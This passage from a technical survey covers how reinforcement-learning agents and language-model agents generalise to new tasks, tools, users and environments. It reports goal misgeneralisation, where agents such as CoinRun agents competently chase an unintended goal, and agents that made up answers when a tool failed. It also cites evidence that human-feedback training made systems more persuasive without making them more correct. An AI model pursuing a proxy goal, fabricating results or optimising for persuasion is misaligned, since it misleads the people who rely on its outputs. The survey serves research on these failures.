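The number of pairs of different starts and goals also grows quickly with the number of boxes. One box on 100 squares gives 9,900 pairs, while two distinguishable boxes give about 98 million. This may partly explain why the forward-backward agents could sometimes move one cube but never two.

### Following an instruction

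With language, a person can ask an agent for new combinations of familiar actions and objects. An agent that has lifted twenty objects and pushed ten of them should be able to push the other ten when told to. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalization in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train agents in a simulated room and found that they could follow many instructions they had never received before. Their success depended on how many words and objects they had met in training, and on the viewpoint from which they saw the room. However, combining familiar actions and objects does not teach an agent new movements, so a robot that has never unscrewed anything gains little from knowing the word "unscrew".

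An agent may also learn to ignore the instruction if the image already reveals the task. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on demonstrations of two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. They then paired the instruction for one task with the camera position of the other. Several policies performed the task associated with the camera position and reached for the wrong bowl.

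Policies given the same data produced different results. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, never followed the camera cue. When Gerigk and colleagues swapped its pretrained vision-language network for another, the cue generally had more influence, even when the replacement scored higher on general benchmarks. But avoiding the cue was not enough for success, since SmolVLA followed some of the crossed instructions at every camera difference only if it had also learned from earlier robot data.

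The remedy adds a classifier that predicts the task from the image features, and trains the vision network to make the classifier fail. The camera position then becomes a less reliable signal of the task, and the policy relies more on the words. The remedy often eliminated the problem, both in simulation and on real robots.

### Learning from a few trials

A third option is to let the agent practise, as the recurrent network RL² did on small problems. In 2023 DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team did the same on a far larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*.

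The Adaptive Agent (AdA) was trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Each task combined a landscape, some objects, a goal and a set of rules, such as one that turned two objects into a third when they touched. Some rules were hidden, so the agent had to discover them by experiment. It had several trials at each task and kept its memory between them. As the agent improved, a curriculum selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it.

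With its weights frozen, AdA improved from trial to trial on tasks it had never seen, about as fast as human players on a set of hand-designed tasks. It did better as its memory component grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and larger networks gained more from extra trials. Enlarging the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also helped. But AdA learned everything from scratch inside XLand, so the results do not show that it could adapt elsewhere.

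Some later systems get their ability to adapt from pretrained language models instead. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, leave the model's weights unchanged and let it learn by rewriting a text file:

1. The model studies one demonstration and writes notes on the objects, the steps and how to grasp things.
2. It practises in a simulator and revises the notes after failures. It may not write down coordinates, which would apply to only one scene.
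3. It freezes the notes and uses them in new scenes.

The new method succeeded in 83.4% of trials across 50 simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 61.7% for the best conventionally trained policy, which had 50 demonstrations per task. Changing the appearance of the scenes barely affected the new method (83.6% against 83.2%), while one widely used trained policy fell from 77.8% to 1.9%.

The comparison reflects more than the difference between two ways of learning, because Fang and colleagues also gave their model depth cameras, a motion planner and ready-made grasping tools, and the simulator's records helped to diagnose failures during practice. Each note also covers only one task, so every new task needs its own demonstration and practice.

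### Changing the rules for a language model

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train language models. The state is the text so far, an action is a response or a call to a software tool, and the reward depends on whether the result is correct. The main alternative is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers.

In an influential paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks. One is a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and the other is navigation through real streets. They first gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some supervised training, then continued with one of the two methods, using the same amount of computation for each.

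When the rules changed, the jack, queen and king counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in testing, or "left" and "right" replaced compass directions. When the appearance changed, the policy trained on black cards and was tested on red ones, or trained in New York and was tested in cities around the world. The table gives scores under these changes.

| Task and change | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
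|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new rule | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new rule | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, though by widely varying amounts, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them all. The navigation scores under the new rule count correct steps, and the other scores count completed tasks. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed about 85% of card games under the new rule. The largest gain came from a test with only 18 routes.

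Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed without supervised training first, because the model's answers were too disorganised to earn reward. After too much supervised training, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rules. It raised the score under the new card rule by 6 points when the model could revise its answer up to ten times after feedback, compared with half a point when the model had one attempt.

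### Was reinforcement learning the cause?

Later work disputes the explanation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' supervised examples lacked long written reasoning. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that the fixed wording of the instructions was also a cause. If every training prompt names the same four directions, the model can ignore that part of the prompt.

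The test used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a grid. The prompt told the model to answer with numbers, but the scoring program accepted only the old words for the directions. The supervised model still succeeded 93% of the time, so it could solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instruction. Other versions of the training data gave the directions random names in each example, added written reasoning, or did both. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

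| Training | Familiar puzzles | Letters for directions | Larger grid | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 64% | 19% |
| SFT, varied names | 91% | 92% | 53% | 9% |
| SFT, with reasoning | 100% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 97% | 74% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 34% | 10% |

Varying the names solved the instruction problem, and reasoning helped with harder puzzles. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. In Sokoban, Lin and colleagues rewarded the model for choosing the same move as an expert program, not for solving the puzzle. Their Llama model reached only 43% on familiar puzzles, so the training was probably poor. The reasoning examples also came from a model that had learned each task by reinforcement learning.

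Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, raise a different objection, that reinforcement learning and SFT usually learn from different amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which generated eight answers per problem, raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse. SFT on about 39,000 correct answers came close to reinforcement learning, and SFT on 138,000 answers, most of them wrong, did about as well. The wrong answers may have helped because they contained correct intermediate steps.

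SFT on a mixture of answers did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of those answers came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced. Hou and colleagues' results therefore suggest that SFT can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, given enough examples, but they do not show that a developer could skip reinforcement learning.

### New environments and new tools

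Many applications require an agent to take a long series of actions in an unfamiliar environment. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with reinforcement learning in one of five text environments and tested them in the other four. The table shows changes in percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training environment | Change there | Average change elsewhere |
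|---|---|---|
| Online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household tasks | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Within one environment, skills carried over well. Training on easy shopping tasks raised the success rate on hard ones from 17% to 78%. Across environments, the average gain was only 3.4 points, and results depended on what the two environments had in common. Practice with a search engine taught the agent to write short, specific queries, and its score in the shopping environment rose from 29% to 47%. After training in the grid world, the agent's shopping score fell to 10%. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list of available actions that the grid world gives at every step, which the shopping environment doesn't provide.

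Training in one environment after another caused little forgetting. An agent trained in the shop environment scored 86.5% there before it was trained on the crafting game and 86.3% afterwards.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found more harm than Xi and colleagues did. They started from a Llama model that had already learned a little about shopping, household and laboratory tasks. Training it further in any one of four environments lowered its score in each of the other three. The starting point could explain part of the difference, because this model had recently learned skills that it could lose.

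Training seemed to do less harm to scores in other environments when the training environment had long descriptions and required long plans. Sokoban did less damage than the realistic household tasks. With only four environments, this pattern could be a coincidence, so Liu and colleagues tested description length directly by adding irrelevant sentences to the descriptions in half the training episodes. This raised average scores in other environments by 6% to 33% in relative terms, but eight of the nine scores were still below the starting model's.

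An environment can also stay the same while its tools change. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained agents to look up places and do calculations, then altered the tools:

- When tools had new names, or an error message pointed to a replacement, agents trained by reinforcement learning coped better than supervised ones.
- When one tool suddenly needed the output of another that used to come after it, both kinds of agent did much worse. They often kept to the old order even though the documentation gave the new one.
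- When an essential tool failed and had no replacement, both usually made up an answer. Supervised agents ignored the error, while the others often mentioned it first. Reinforcement learning had rewarded only answers, never a justified refusal.

Altering 30% of the supervised training examples in similar ways raised the rate of correct refusals from 0.2% to 99.6% and reduced the points lost to reversed tools from 28 to 10. Lv and colleagues did not try the same changes with reinforcement learning.

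### Simulated users

An assistant that talks to people also faces a reality gap. Its dynamics include how the user replies, and developers usually train it with another language model playing the user. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), an agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real users but 82–84% when leading language models played the users. The simulated users were more cooperative and explicit than real people.

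*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested trained assistants on 283 people. An assistant trained with a role-playing model earned higher rewards from that model, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the assistant was trained with a simulator that had itself been trained on real users' messages, they preferred it 58% of the time. On a separate benchmark, using a larger role-playing model brought no further gain, but using a larger simulator trained on real messages did. The advantage of that kind of simulator was greatest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding, where the right answer depends little on the conversation.

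Phan and colleagues also trained a simulator on human conversations. Agents that practised with it did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. This is encouraging because Suh and colleagues found that tests with unfamiliar simulators agreed with their human study, but it is still weaker evidence than success with people.

### Breadth of training or pretraining?

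More varied training environments help. In *Agent World Model* (2026), reinforcement learning in 10 generated software environments made a language model much worse on other benchmarks, while 100 environments improved it and 526 improved it further. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score on four benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments grew from 0 to nearly 2,000, with smaller gains after the first 500.

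The kind of variety also matters. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models and found that, as the amount of data grows, adding new tools and databases becomes more useful than adding tasks. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), in *WebGym*, trained agents on nearly 300,000 web tasks and report a substantial improvement on sites the agents had never visited. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports that practice on generated websites also helped with desktop and mobile apps.

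Pretraining affects what an agent can learn from this practice. Liu and colleagues' Llama model almost never completed a laboratory task, even after extensive reinforcement learning, because there were hardly any successes to reward. It needed demonstrations first. Those demonstrations and other examples also reduced the loss of the skills they covered when the model trained on another task. After Sokoban training, the shopping score fell by 56% without the examples and by 11% with them. Skills the examples did not cover were more easily lost. After shopping practice, the Sokoban score rose by 2% without the examples and fell by 36% with them.

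Pretraining also makes it harder to tell what counts as a new task. A language model has probably read about Sokoban, household chores and making 24 from four cards, so success in an "unseen" environment may draw on knowledge from pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. AdA had no pretraining, so it avoids this problem and gives the clearest evidence that broad practice alone can teach an agent to adapt. Fang and colleagues' robot system is close to the opposite case, since its weights never change and its general abilities come from pretraining. To measure how much pretraining and broad practice each contribute, researchers would have to vary both in one experiment, for example by training models with different pretraining on the same sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 environments.

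## Can an agent keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal?

If a red patch lies under the target throughout training, the robot arm gets the same reward for pushing the box to the patch as for pushing it to the target. If someone then moves the patch, the arm may still push the box smoothly, but to the patch instead of the target. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which two goals give the same reward in training and, after a change, the agent competently pursues the one its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses "goal" for any task that the agent's behaviour can be seen as solving well, whether or not the network represents that task internally.

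### The moved coin

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right earns the same reward as seeking the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

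An agent that runs right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, with the same number of levels and steps, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures, and more random placement reduced them further. Small variations were less effective in another game, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse still went there when the cheese was placed elsewhere. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, probably because the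 corner was still a good guide to where the cheese was.

Langosco and colleagues also examined what the CoinRun agents had learned. PPO trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates returns. The critic gave high estimates near the end of a level, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. When the researchers let agents pass through the end wall, the agents kept running right in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals, so correcting the critic alone might not correct the policy.

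### Three ways to fail

A low return after a change does not show that the agent has the wrong goal. With the red patch, three different failures are possible:

| Failure | What the arm does after the patch moves | Return under the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of competence | Freezes or misses the box | Low |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pushes the box neatly to the patch | Low |
| Misspecified reward | Pushes the box neatly to the patch, which the designer rewarded by mistake | High |

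The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of a misspecified reward. Training on human feedback made AI systems more persuasive to the people who judged their answers, but no more likely to answer correctly.

Shah and colleagues produced the other two failures in one agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and it trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around obstacles to follow it and collected repeated penalties, which it could see in its observations. The agent's skill made the result worse, since standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

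Langosco and colleagues separate the two failures formally by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is heading for some goal or that it is following a fixed rule that responds only to the square in front of it. In a simple grid, the goal explanation had a probability of 99.99% for paths to the goal's old position and 7% for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. They constructed these paths by hand, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

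### Goals that persist from earlier training

Many agents train on one task and then on another, so an unintended goal may come from an earlier stage. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes:

1. Train 12 agents, each to reach one object, such as a red cross. The objects combine three colours with four shapes.
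2. Train copies of each agent to reach a second object, which gives another 96 agents.
3. Put every agent in mazes with two objects and record which one it reaches first. Do this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, including pairs with a new colour or new shapes.

They later added 190 agents that had trained with a distracting object in the maze.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs with a clear preference. Shape usually mattered more than colour. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

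Agents often kept their goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained to seek a blue diamond and then a cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises these until the goal object's value reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 9, all values start at 0, and a shape's value grows twice as fast as a colour's. Training on a red cross then gives red a value of 3 and the cross a value of 6. If the agent has already trained on a red ring, red starts at 3, so the red cross needs only 6 more. Training adds 2 to red and 4 to the cross, which leaves red at 5 and the cross at 4.

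| Training | Value of red | Value of ring | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Blue ring, then red cross | 3 | 6 | 6 |

In this example, an agent trained on a red ring and then on a red cross would choose a green ring over a green cross, even though it trained on the cross last. The order of training matters only when the goals share a feature, as Brown and Young also observed.

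The full model has 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all 298 agents, and lets training on one feature affect the value of others. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs with a clear preference, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87% for one that treated both stages as simultaneous. Knowing an agent's earlier goals therefore improves predictions of its behaviour considerably, but knowing which stage came first adds little on average. The study used one type of network, simple mazes and a single training run per agent, so the same model may not work for larger systems.

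### Making the goals come apart in training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. Designers could include situations where the goals differ, but they may not know which situations those are. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem.

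Rare examples may also have too little influence. Suppose the coin has moved in one training level in 1,000, and an agent that runs right always misses it there. Running right reduces the average reward by only 0.1%, so training may stop before the agent learns anything better. In that level, however, the agent's *regret* (the best achievable return minus its own return) is the full value of the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than domain randomisation, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. They also cannot help if the goals never differ in any level that the designer's program can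 generate.

An agent could instead ask for help when the goal it learned differs from the intended one. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake. That internal state did not seem to represent the coin, so moving the coin would not have made the situation register as unfamiliar. An encoder that discards everything irrelevant to the training reward can therefore discard the evidence that something has changed.

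*CoinRun* describes an agent that pursued the moved coin, but only after further learning in the test levels without any reward information, so this was not zero-shot generalisation.

### Shaped rewards

Another option is to carry over the reward instead of the policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. That reward can then be used to train a new policy under different dynamics. But different rewards can explain the same demonstrations, just as different goals can explain an agent's success in CoinRun.

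Some of these differences are harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning. They choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

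Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), provided that the final state's potential is 0 if the episode ends. The agent's actions cannot change the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. This argument doesn't depend on the dynamics, so it holds in every environment.

Other additions can change the best policy. If the arm earns an extra point whenever the box moves closer to the target but loses nothing when it moves away, it can keep earning points by pushing the box back and forth. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, potential-based shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping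 without this guarantee.

### The same behaviour, a different reward

Suppose a box can be on the left, middle or right square, and an agent earns 1 for each step the box is on the right square. From the middle, button 1 moves the box right and button 2 moves it left, and the box then stays where it lands. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best returns from the left, middle and right squares are 0, 9 and 10.

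If Φ equals these best returns, the shaped reward is 0 for moving right from the middle (0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9), −9 for moving left, and 0 for staying on either outer square. A program that infers rewards might record "button 1 earns 0, button 2 earns −9", which explains the expert's behaviour as well as the original reward does. The table shows the returns from the middle before and after someone swaps the buttons.

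| Reward | Button 1, original | Button 2, original | Button 1, swapped | Button 2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Shaped by the actual next square | 0 | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| Recorded for each button | 0 | −9 | 0 | −9 |

At first, all three rewards favour button 1. After the swap, the true and shaped rewards favour button 2. The reward recorded for each button still favours button 1, even though that button now sends the box left and earns nothing.

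### Separating the reward from the dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid learning a reward that is tied to the original dynamics. Their method, AIRL, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy π and collect its steps alongside the expert's.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the two. Its estimate that a step came from the expert is

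D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

3. Train the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s). This favours steps that look like the expert's and adds a bonus for randomness.

When the policy matches the expert, the classifier can no longer tell them apart, and f measures how good each action is compared with the value of the state. In the example, f is 0 for moving right and −9 for moving left, ignoring the bonus for randomness. The network g receives only the state, so it cannot store a separate reward for each button, while h has the form of a potential and absorbs the shaping. After training, the engineer keeps g as the reward and discards h.

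Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under several assumptions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The expert acts optimally, apart from some randomness.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The three-square example fails the last condition because no action leads to the middle. h(middle) then appears only in the difference g(middle) − h(middle), so the demonstrations cannot determine the middle square's reward. A third button that kept the box in the middle would link all three squares. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead states a condition on the rank of the transition matrix.

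In one test, Fu and colleagues used demonstrations of a four-legged simulated robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130. A policy that had only learned to imitate the expert scored −59 when transferred to the altered robot, and one trained on the true reward scored 316. However, restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the dynamics don't change. On one such running task, AIRL scored 892 with the restriction and 1,840 without it.

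### Demonstrations from several environments

If the reward may depend on actions, demonstrations from a second environment can help identify it. In the example, an expert with swapped buttons would press button 2, which rules out the reward function that assigns a value to each button. Earlier work showed that two experts are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if their dynamics satisfy a mathematical condition and their policies are known exactly.

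*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this condition is not enough when the learner has a limited number of demonstrations. In its two-state example, one state earns 1 per step. Actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second, so both experts behave nearly at random. The exact opposite of the true reward fits their behaviour almost as well as the true one. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on the opposite reward loses about 4.8 points, on a scale where earning 1 at every step gives 10. The environments therefore have to differ enough to affect what the experts do.

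*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing where to collect demonstrations, so that fewer are needed. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests each new demonstration in the environment likely to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In a test with 100 small mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. This version often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert moved at random in those mazes, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally good.

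They also used sets of ten random environments with 20 states each, and tested the learned rewards on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations. In the evenly diverse sets, every environment differs strongly from the others. In the mixed sets, some are similar and some are very different.

| Where the demonstrations came from | Evenly diverse set | Mixed set |
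|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Cycling first, then chosen | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One environment, copying actions without learning a reward | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Choosing environments helped most in the mixed sets. With demonstrations from only one environment, learning a reward did worse than copying the expert's actions, so a learned reward does not always transfer better than a policy.

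Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it. The method assumes a nearly optimal expert and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The team has tested it only in environments small enough for exact calculation.

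## Does robustness to one kind of change bring robustness to the others?

Most generalisation methods target one kind of change, and their designers test them on that kind. When researchers test the same agents on several kinds of change separately, a method that performs well on one often performs poorly on another.

### Five changes in one grid

Wibowo and colleagues split a single step of interaction into five parts, where s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward:

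p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

The first factor can change only at the start of an episode, since the dynamics produce every later state. The third factor includes how the agent carries out its policy, such as the precision of its arithmetic.

They trained DQN, PPO and A2C, another standard algorithm, to reach a target in a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles. The agent sees only the cells around it. After 250 episodes they changed one part, then let the agent go on learning for another 150:

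- **Starting state.** The agent starts on the right-hand side instead of at the bottom.
- **Observation.** The agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions.
- **Policy implementation.** The agent rounds its action scores to coarse steps before choosing.
- **Dynamics.** The obstacles move one cell per step instead of standing still.
- **Reward.** The cost of moving rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, while the reward for the target and the penalty for hitting an obstacle both fall from 10 to 1.

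Before the change, DQN succeeded in 96% of episodes, A2C in 81% and PPO in 73%. The table shows the lowest success rate after the change, followed by the rate at the end, averaged over five runs.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 29%, then 48% | 58%, then 81% | 33%, then 62% |
| Observation | 17%, then 61% | 33%, then 65% | 54%, then 90% |
| Policy implementation | 72%, then 77% | 76%, then 78% | 75%, then 83% |
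| Dynamics | 66%, then 91% | 41%, then 44% | 29%, then 40% |
| Reward | 46%, then 68% | 53%, then 61% | 50%, then 62% |

Each algorithm finished first under at least one change. DQN would have looked best if the only change had been moving obstacles, and PPO if it had been a shifted view. However, the results varied widely between runs, and some of the differences are small. PPO was still improving when the change came, which may explain part of its recovery. The reward test kept the same target, so it gives little evidence about new tasks.

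The agents kept learning, so these figures measure adaptation, not zero-shot generalisation. Wibowo and colleagues also report the immediate drop in success rate, but it never exceeds 2 percentage points. Each success rate is an average over the previous 50 episodes, so the first episode after the change can lower it by at most 2 points.

### Noise, new scenes and new arms

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which an experimenter can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. In one test, PPO learned to make a simulated cheetah run and earned a return of 5,751 without noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut the return to 901 when it was in the observations and to 3,790 when it was in the actions, though noise of the same size may not be an equally strong disturbance in both cases. Gu and colleagues found weaknesses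 in every group of methods they tried, but they tested different methods on different disturbances, so their results cannot show which is the most robust overall.

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, make a more direct comparison. They trained each agent in one fixed scene and tested it zero-shot under several visual changes. On three simulated tasks with a robot hand, they compared these methods, among others:

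- VRL3 is the base algorithm, with no special protection against visual changes.
- PIE-G uses an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.
- SGQN works out which pixels matter most to the agent's decisions and trains it to rely on them.
- SRM randomly removes some of the coarse or fine detail from training images.

The table gives success rates under the harder version of each change. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training rates from published learning curves.

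| Method | Training | New colours | Video background | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| SGQN | 89% | 32% | 32% | 51% |
| PIE-G | 86% | 60% | 56% | 16% |
| SRM | 67% | 37% | 34% | 13% |

PIE-G did best with new colours and backgrounds, but only SGQN still worked reasonably well after the camera moved. SRM did best on a driving task with changed weather and lighting. No method coped well with new road layouts or a different robot arm. Wibowo and colleagues estimate that every method lost between 75% and 84% of its training return with a new arm. Yuan and colleagues point out that these two changes affect the dynamics as well as the image, so learning to tolerate new colours is not enough.

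How researchers classify a change affects what such results seem to show. Wibowo and colleagues count a new wall colour as a changed starting state and a moving background as changed dynamics, and they count only changes such as a moved camera as changed observations. In Kirk and colleagues' framework, all three can count as changes to the observations. Under Wibowo and colleagues' narrower definition, none of the 11 studies they classified tested a change in observations.

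### When one task's noise is another task's signal

Preparing for one kind of change can also make an agent worse at another. Suppose the arm can again wait or push a box onto or off its target, and a nearby lamp turns red or green at random each step. Task A gives a reward of 1 for each step the box is on the target. Task B gives a reward of 1 for pushing when the lamp is red and for waiting when it is green.

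| Box | Lamp | Best action in task A | Best action in task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On target | Green | Wait | Wait |
| On target | Red | Wait | Push |
| Off target | Green | Push | Wait |
| Off target | Red | Push | Push |

A bisimulation-based encoder trained on task A can keep one code for each box position and ignore the lamp, like the wall's colour in the earlier example. A policy that uses these codes is then robust to any change in the lamp. In task B, though, every such policy earns 0.5 per step on average, while a policy that observes the lamp can earn 1. Training the policy further does not raise that average unless the encoder changes too.

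Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES has to learn a new representation when the reward changes. On the reaching task, their encoder seems to treat a scene and its rotated copy as alike. This is efficient while only the arm's position relative to the goal matters. But if a later task rewarded pointing the arm at the left-hand wall, the encoder might already have discarded the arm's direction.

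### One changed transition

Successor features and forward-backward representations can handle new rewards because they predict where each policy leads. Those predictions hold only for the dynamics in the training data, so these methods can fail when the dynamics change.

In the earlier example, a policy pushes a box along three squares and leaves it on the third, with discounted visits of 1, 0.9 and 8.1. A second policy leaves the box on the first square, with discounted visits of 10, 0 and 0. A new task gives a reward of 0.5 per step while the box is on the first square and 1 while it is on the third. The agent predicts a return of 0.5 + 8.1 = 8.6 for pushing the box and 5 for leaving it, so it pushes.

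Now a ridge appears between the second and third squares, and the box stops in front of it. The pushing policy's true visits become 1, 9 and 0, so it earns 0.5. The agent knows the reward exactly but still picks the worse policy, because its predictions don't reflect the one transition that changed.

Training on data from several environments does not by itself make an agent robust to changes in dynamics. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) shows that forward-backward representations trained on such data average over the different dynamics. If the door is on the left in some rooms and on the right in others, the network blends the futures predicted for the two layouts, and the resulting policy may suit neither.

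### Handling new rewards and new dynamics together

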